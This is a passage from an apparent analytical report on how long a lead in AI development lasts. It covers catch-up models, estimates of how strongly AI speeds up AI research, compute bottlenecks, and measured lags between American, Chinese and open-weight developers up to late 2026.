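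The follower advances in two ways. Its own research speeds up as its computing power and its AI systems improve. Diffusion adds a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, 10.6% in Gan's main case. If *a* is the follower's own speed, *G* the gap and *δ* the share that diffusion closes each month, the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*. Treating *a* as constant, a follower catches a halted leader after

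ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

The catch-up time is longer than the clock-time lead because diffusion fades. Here is an example with round numbers. The follower is 100 units behind and moves at 16.7 units a month, the same speed as the leader, so its clock-time lag is six months. It finds 3.3 units a month itself and gets the other 13.3 from the leader. Then the leader stops:

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, units a month |
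|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 13 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months but takes another six to cover the rest, because it has less and less left to copy. Gan's full calculation, in which the follower's own research speeds up, also gives a catch-up time of 12 months. In that calculation, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

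The 12 months and the six-month lag are both inputs to Gan's model. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to. According to Gan, the group proposes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. The group gives the 18-month takeoff "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

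The 81% is the value that makes the lag and the catch-up time consistent. In the simpler version with constant research speed, if the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag raises diffusion's share to 94% and an eight-month lag lowers it to 58%. Gan describes the share as "model-implied rather than directly measured".

### What happens when the follower is stronger

Gan's main follower does very little research of its own. At the same date and capability, its research would run at only 13% of the leader's full speed, which is what it could achieve with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. (The percentages differ because, in this model, quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research.) Gan therefore also tries followers that are still six months behind but depend less on copying:

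| Share of progress from diffusion | Follower's research capacity, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Catch-up time if the follower starts after a 24-month mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 0% | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

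A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to catch up, less than its six-month lag, because it makes the same progress with more compute than the leader had at the time. Gan assumes that this follower learns nothing from the leader. If it could also copy the leader, it would catch up sooner.

The right-hand column shows a lead becoming worth less time while the gap stays the same. Both sides stop improving their AI for two years but keep adding chips. If the follower then breaks the agreement, it has far more computing power to close the same gap.

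Gan also calculates how much the leader could gain by making its rival's work harder. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

A leader that slows down keeps its lead much longer than one that stops. In the round-number example, slowing from 16.7 to 10 units a month shrinks the gap towards 50 units, and the follower overtakes only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own 3.3 units a month. In Gan's full model, the leader normally spends half of its compute on research but could cut that share to less than 1% and still stay in front. If both sides race at full speed, the leader finishes first, and if it stopped at any point, the follower would need at least 9.9 months to catch up.

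The lead is this durable partly because of how Gan models copying. Diffusion stops when the gap closes, so it can bring the follower up to the leader's level but not past it. The simulation therefore leaves out the kind of follower Whitfill described, which rents the leader's best model and uses it to build a better one.

A leader that loses first place can regain it. Gan considers a leader that keeps to a 36-month pause while the follower breaks it from the start. The follower passes the paused leader after 12 months, but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with three years' worth of additional chips and reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. A forecaster would therefore get a different answer about who leads in month 13 than about who finishes first.

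### What decides durability in the two models

| | Sytsma | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| What the model measures | Ratio of the two economies' incomes | Months the follower needs to catch a halted leader |
| Period | 20 years | An 18-month takeoff and any pauses |
| Time for diffusion to halve a technology gap | 2.3 years at the fastest | 6.5 months |
| What matters most for a lead | Whether a technology gap widens itself | The follower's own research and the rate of diffusion |
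| Where those values come from | Speed-up estimates multiplied by an assumed share that stays with the leader | A lag and a catch-up time taken from a scenario |

The models measure technology on different scales, but their halving times can be compared. Gan's diffusion is more than three times faster than the fastest that Sytsma allows, and is equivalent to a yearly λx of about −1.3. That figure comes from one scenario author's guess about catch-up time. If Sytsma's range ran from −1.3 to 0.50 instead of from −0.30 to 0.50, only 28% of the draws would be positive, and the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap, Sytsma's headline result, would fall from about half to roughly a quarter.

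Fast diffusion can also coexist with accelerating progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which is not part of either model, offers a compact way to see this.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives each developer in a network one number for how strongly its improvements contribute to its own next improvements, and other numbers for how strongly they contribute to its rivals' improvements.

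An example with invented numbers shows why transfer between two developers matters. In the latest research cycle, the leader improved by 10 units and the follower by 6. Without transfer, if each developer's next gain is 1.1 times its last, they improve by 11 and 6.6. Their total gain and the gap between their gains both grow by 10%. Now suppose that each developer's next gain is 0.8 times its own last gain plus 0.3 times its rival's. They improve by 9.8 and 7.8. Their total gain again grows by 10%, but the gap between their gains halves, and it will halve again in every later cycle. Total progress accelerates equally in both cases, but the leader pulls away at an increasing rate only without transfer.

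Researchers have measured some of the quantities in these models, but mostly the less important ones. Economists know capital's share of income well, but Sytsma found that lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of diverging runs by less than one percentage point. Construction records show that chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build. Spending on cloud infrastructure, at roughly $410 billion a year in late 2025, supports the low end of the range for μ, while the high end assumes a mobilisation on the scale of a war. For β and ρ, which drive the flywheel, Sytsma found no empirical precedent and let them vary from 0 to 1.

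The most important unknown in Gan's simulations is how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Measuring the lag between two developers would not reveal it. Most of the followers Gan compares are six months behind and keep pace with the leader until it stops, but diffusion from the leader supplies between 0% and 81% of their progress, and they take 6 to 12 months to catch up.

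## How strongly AI speeds up AI research

The most influential parameter in Sytsma's simulations depends partly on how much faster research would go if AI did all of it. Nobody can observe that yet, so forecasters study how quickly software improved in the past as more people worked on it, and how much today's AI systems add to research. Their estimates put the feedback loop close to the point where progress would accelerate by itself, but are too uncertain to show which side of that point it is on.

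### Inferring r from past software progress

Most estimates of r, the returns to research, start from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The paper uses an equation from growth economics in which the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where I is current research effort and A is the efficiency already reached. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and r is λ divided by β.

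When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two rates. In computer vision, software efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 13/9, or 1.45, times for each doubling of researchers. Erdil and colleagues also used statistical methods that allow for chance, which gave the following results:

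| Field | Progress in efficiency | Measure of effort | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–22 | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–19 | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
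| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| The chess program Stockfish | 255 measurements, 2013–24 | Test games run per day | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |

The first four estimates each rest on one observation, the average rate of progress over the whole period. One observation can narrow a guess about r, but it can't test whether the equation is right. Chess has enough data for a test, and in that test the measure of effort did help predict progress. But dividing the growth rates for chess gives an r of 2.4, three times the better estimate, so this shortcut can be far off.

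The measure of effort, a count of authors, is also a guess. It counts a student writing a first paper the same as a researcher at a leading laboratory, and it leaves out the growing supply of compute. When Erdil and colleagues applied the method to the American economy, their results were consistent with the number of researchers having no effect on productivity. The five fields also don't include language models, the kind of AI that developers now use for research.

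### From 1.4 to 1.2

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson adapted these figures to automated AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the American computing workforce grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. After allowing for gains that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities, they got a range of about 1 to 4. Past progress took place while compute was growing quickly, so they halved the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stays the same.

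Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time, starting from computer vision, which they consider the field with the best data:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
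| No new hardware scale brings new easy improvements | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its ceiling by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the other three cut the result by 70%. The final r is above 1 only if each judgment is about right. For example, the factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 gives a final r of 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5.

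Davidson and Houlden assume that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and treat equal ratios as equally likely, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This gives a ln 3.6 / ln 9 = 58% chance that r is above 1, which they report as about 60%. If both ends of the range were half as high, the chance would be 27%. The 60% therefore expresses their uncertainty about r, and no statistical test supports it.

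### How strong the loop is now

An r above 1 matters once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could already sustain its own acceleration while people do part of the work. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in staff, compute or any other outside input. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is above 1:

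- The return to research, meaning the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of all research effort, including compute. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of software on capability. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
- The effect of capability on research, meaning the proportion by which one more point on the index raises research effort.

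The effect on research is the least known of the three values. Given the other two, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's own figures. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9%. Applying the same method to other measures that Cunningham and colleagues list gives this comparison:

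| Evidence | Reported gain | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop (needs to exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4–2 times | 2–4% | 0.14–0.28 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, 2026 | 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | 14% | 0.84 |

All three estimates show an effect too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, and they probably overstate it. People tend to overrate how much time a tool saves them, more code is not the same as more research, and engineers' work is only one input to research.

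Two other considerations point the opposite way. The 9% is an average over 16 points, but the loop's present strength depends on the gain from the latest point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also assume efficiency triples each year, but they cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain from all sources of software progress. If that estimate were right and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1, and the fourfold uplift would give a loop strength of about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

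Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. In a note for METR (2026), they call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their method still improves on earlier work because a developer could repeat it with each new model. Estimates of r from past decades change slowly, while the gain per index point could cross the threshold within a year.

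### What developers spend and delegate

Spending gives a second way to estimate the effect of capability on research. If developers divide their budgets sensibly, they will spend more on AI labour the more it adds. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the effect per index point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by γ, which measures how many extra copies of a model are worth as much as one more point of capability. Older studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a developer would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI systems if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15.

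No developer publishes that share, but OpenAI has released some related figures. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. In its November update, OpenAI said that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. AI labour has quickly become a large expense, but these figures don't show whether it is near half of the total, because OpenAI also spends heavily on experiments.

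The agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which allows another rough check. If the tasks they completed took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, such work would have gone 1.3 times as fast as without AI in March and 1.9 times as fast in October, a gain of about 5% a month. Anthropic's models gained roughly one index point a month over the period in the table. If OpenAI's improved at a similar pace, the gain was about 5% per point, again well below 15%. However, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and an agent that fails can still save someone time.

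AI also helps much more with some parts of research than with others. Cunningham and colleagues note that models outperform people at optimising code even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. They expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". For example, suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency almost doubles, but improving the same process further would save almost nothing. A leader that pulled ahead in such a spurt would then slow down until AI could improve the other process too, and its rivals could use the same methods to catch up.

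### Does limited compute stop the loop?

Even if AI did all the thinking, testing ideas would still take chips, and a developer cannot add chips as fast as it can copy software. Whether this stops the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking eventually adds almost nothing, just as a bakery with one oven can't keep raising its output by hiring bakers.

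The difference becomes very large when AI labour is abundant. The figures below come from the standard equation for two equally important inputs, with compute for experiments held constant. The last column uses 900 times as much labour because Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 900 times |
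|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.5 | 4.3 | 240 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how the developers' mix of researchers and compute changed as the relative price of the two changed. Compute came out as a substitute for labour when they counted it directly, but as a complement in a second version of the model that allowed for the growing size of the best models.

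Suppose a developer has 100 times as much compute per researcher as it had five years ago, but training one leading model also takes 100 times as much. If all compute counts equally, the developer has replaced labour with compute. If only experiments on full-size models are informative, it can run no more of them per researcher than before, so it has not replaced any labour. The dispute over whether compute can replace labour is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

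Those who expect the self-improvement loop to continue argue that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. AI systems with plenty of time to think could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop experiments as soon as the results are clear, and work more on methods that need little compute.

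The main evidence on the other side is that some improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that algorithms for the initial training of language models became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. If that pattern is inherent in the technology, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of useful discoveries sooner than past trends suggest. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that developers had little reason to look for methods suited to small clusters because they were about to have larger ones.

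Davidson and Houlden's model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, for which the equations give neither a ceiling nor easy substitution. If the true value is well below 1, the model overstates the acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not stop explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Its analysis also includes hardware research and the wider economy. In a simple simulation, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Six years is a long time in a race between firms a few months apart, and the result depends partly on progress outside the software feedback loop.

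Experiments could settle more of this than historical data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and compute that teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But in the table, doubling labour speeds up research by 1.3 to 1.5 times whatever the elasticity, and managers could hardly tell such similar speedups apart. A tenfold change in labour would be far more informative, and AI makes it affordable.

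### Better judgment as a substitute for chips

A developer can also make up for a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments, an ability researchers call "research taste". If an AI system learned twice as much from each unit of compute as the people it replaced, that would be like having twice as many chips.

In the table of research speeds, abundant labour can't raise the speed above 2 if the elasticity is 0.5. If researchers learned twice as much from each chip, the limit would be 4. So even if labour and compute are strong complements, the loop can continue as long as each new model wastes less compute than the last. That can't go on forever, because a researcher who runs only the necessary experiments has no waste left to cut.

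One way to test research taste is to compare models' opinions with those of experts. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and experienced researchers rated. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher agrees with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. A test like this can show whether a model has caught up with experts but not how far it has overtaken them, because a model that was right when the experts were wrong would lose points. Measuring how much compute each model needs to reach the same research result would be more useful for estimating the strength of the loop.

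### Time needed to train each model

Training time also limits the speedup, because a better system can't help with research until its developer has trained it, and the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson think developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could train a model that was effectively 10 times as large in a third of the time.

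*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a formula for the fastest rate at which gains can compound, however much compute the developer adds. The limit is ln(R) divided by the length of a development cycle, where R is how much improvement each unit of improvement leads to one cycle later, after allowing for research getting harder. If R is 1.5, the limit is about 7% a month with a six-month cycle and 20% a month with a two-month cycle. A developer that shortened its cycle could therefore gain more on a rival than one that only bought more chips.

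### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates into a forecast of what would happen after a developer fully automated its AI research. Their simulation holds compute constant and draws each of four quantities at random:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2–32 times | 8 times |
| r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for software to improve, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6–16 | 11 |
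| How many times the pace of research doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 |

The forecast gives about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. The chances of the same amounts within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year's worth of progress means the typical annual gain between 2020 and 2024 from better software and more compute combined. Software supplied about half of that gain, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as it did in those years to deliver three years of progress in one.

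The forecast seems to depend mostly on the assumed immediate speed-up. In the assumed range, the speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding six times and a 17% chance of exceeding 20 times, which would deliver ten years of progress in one. The simulations gave similar figures of 57% and 18%, so acceleration in some runs and slowdown in others seem roughly to cancel out over the first year.

The evidence for the immediate speed-up is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers' estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Another group said that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, from which the forecasters inferred a speed-up of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below most of these estimates, and treat only the first digit of their results as meaningful. They also warn that less capable AI systems may make the easy improvements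 before full automation, which would make the speed-up smaller.

These probabilities assume that full automation has happened and nobody pauses to check for safety. Forecasts that do not assume full automation are much lower. In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave 8%.

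For a race, the forecast converts calendar time into progress. At three times the former pace, a six-month lead is worth 18 months of earlier progress:

| Average pace over the year | Chance of at least this pace | Earlier progress in a six-month lead | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former pace | | 6 months | 3 times |
| 3 times | About 60% | 18 months | 30 times |
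| 10 times | About 20% | 5 years | 100,000 times |

The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the follower later speeds up as much as the leader did, the clock-time lead stays at six months in every row, as in the earlier examples.

### Who gets the speed-up

Rivals can rent the models a leader sells, so the leader gains on them only through the speed-up from models it has not released. If capability rises by about one index point a month, and each point adds 9% to research effort, a leader that uses a model three months before anyone else does research about 30% faster than a rival renting the previous model. A six-month head start makes it about 70% faster. At 15% per point, the figures would be 50% and 130%.

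A rival with enough compute could close part of this gap by running more copies of the weaker model. The estimates of γ above imply that a model six points behind would need 2.5 to 6 times as many copies to match the better one. Those estimates come from older models and different tasks, and running more copies may not be enough if the weaker model cannot solve a problem at all.

The dispute over compute also determines which kind of leader benefits most. The next table uses the same equation as before, for two developers that both already have 100 times as much AI labour as they had human labour. One of them then gets four times as much of one input:

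| Elasticity of substitution | Advantage from 4 times the AI labour | Advantage from 4 times the compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 3.6 times | 1.2 times |

If AI labour and chips for experiments are complements, a better model gives its owner almost no advantage beyond a certain point, unless it also chooses better experiments. The developer with the most chips for experiments would then pull ahead, even if it rented its AI researchers from a competitor. If they are substitutes, the lead goes to whoever has the best model and enough chips to run many copies of it. Private compute helps in either case, because AI labour also runs on chips, but private models matter most if the two are substitutes. The developer with the highest benchmark score today would therefore not necessarily gain the most from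 automation.

A leader could try to keep more of the speed-up for itself by withholding its models and methods, but this could slow its own progress. In the earlier example, each developer's next gain was 0.8 times its own last gain plus 0.3 times its rival's. If the leader now shares nothing but still learns from the follower, then over the next three cycles the leader gains 28 units instead of 31, and the follower gains 12 instead of 27. Both gradually slow down, but the leader ends up much further ahead. In this situation, a developer would share if it wanted the fastest progress, but not if it mainly wanted to stay ahead.

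## Gaps between AI developers since 2023

No one has yet observed a race in which AI does most of the research, but several groups have measured the gaps between AI developers in the current race. Since 2023, followers have usually been three to eight months behind the leader. The lag has stayed in that range even though the frontier now advances more than twice as fast as it did in 2023 and 2024. Three American companies have taken turns in first place, and half of their turns lasted less than three months.

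### Open-weight models and closed ones

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between leaders and followers.

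In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent model to have set a record on the index without being significantly better. To test significance, they recalculated the index from many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them.

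That rule favors the follower, because a model that wins only 5% of the comparisons is probably worse. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because the choice of rule alone changes the 2026 figure by two months.

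The choice of index can matter even more. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Applying the same rule to Epoch's scores gives a gap of 6.9 months.

Lags also differ by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the cybersecurity lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The institute cares about the lag because it is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards.

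### Chinese and American developers

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The shortest lag was four months. The longest was 14 months, reached in May 2024 when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

The rule is simple enough to carry forward. On any given day, take the best Chinese model and find the latest American record holder that it matches to within one point. The lag is the time since that American model came out. The table applies the rule to the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

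| Best Chinese model | Released | American record it matched | Lag at release | Lag when the next row's model came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months | 9.4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 7.6 months | 9.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 5.7 months | 7.4 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
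| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.3 months | 6.8 months by September 1 |

The lag drops on the day a follower releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Measurements taken on different days of the same year can therefore give lags of 5.3 and 9.7 months. Averaged over every day from January 1 to September 1, 2026, the lag was 7.3 months, almost the same as the seven-month lag in 2023–25.

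These scores stop before the autumn, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by more than 11 points. Kimi K3 would be 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Chinese developers have released more models since July, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the seven-month average may no longer hold.

### Tests that developers have not seen

Published benchmarks probably make the gap between leading developers and followers look smaller than it is. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch's researchers suspect that open-weight developers do this more aggressively.

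The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, chooses its benchmarks before it sees the results and includes some that are not public. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek reported that the model was roughly level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

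| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software engineering | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, translating programs between languages | No | 78% | 44% |

CAISI combined nine such benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from school exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's ability scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5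 should succeed 93% of the time.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern in 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Lags measured on public benchmarks are therefore probably several months too short.

### Who has been first, and for how long

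Epoch's scores and release dates also show which models have ranked first, and when. The start date for GPT-6 Astra is approximate because its row uses the mid-September scores that Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| New leader | Model that took first place | Date | Margin over the best rival, points | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
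| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 0.3 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 9, 2024 | 1.1 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 2.4 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 2.8 | 23 |
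| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 0.8 | About 100 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 | About 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 5 | 8, then roughly level with OpenAI |

The company in first place changed 11 times in under four years. The median completed period in first place lasted 84 days, and no company stayed first for a full year. Many of the changes may be noise, because the 90% interval around a single model's score is usually 3 to 7 points wide, and in nine of the 11 changes the new leader was ahead by less than 3 points.

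OpenAI nevertheless held first place about 80% of the time, so the answer to "Will today's leader still be first in two years?" depends heavily on whether the lead must be unbroken. On 84% of the days from March 14, 2023 to November 9, 2024, the leading company was also first exactly two years later, but no leader stayed first for the whole two years.

The 84% figure needs a large discount before it can serve as a base rate. Most of it comes from one company during one period, so the roughly 600 days amount to only a few independent observations. It is also weak evidence of lock-in, because OpenAI lost first place five times and had to regain it with a better model.

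Which developer leads also depends on the measure. When Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI had the record on Epoch's index. On the Artificial Analysis index, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led until Fable 5.2 overtook it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of professional work but judged it bad at software engineering. Lee found the same split in September, when GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164 but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. For a self-improvement race, software engineering scores are probably more informative than overall scores.

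### Converting points into months

On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

On November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two models were roughly tied at the top of the index. The conversion had been off by a factor of about 16 in forecasting when OpenAI would catch up.

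The calculation was correct, but it compared a new model with one that was already about two months old, and OpenAI had been working on the successor all along. A hypothetical example shows how release dates alone can create an apparent lead. Two developers improve at exactly the same speed, 14 points a year, and each releases a model every four months, alternating with the other. Each new model beats the rival's latest by 2.3 points, so the two swap first place every two months. Converting points to months shows the newest model two months ahead every time, even though neither developer is ever ahead.

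Converting points to months has other weaknesses. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the record rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate, 5 points would equal ten months. Epoch also revises its scores as new results come in. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 points in September to 169 in November, a change that converts to two and a half months.

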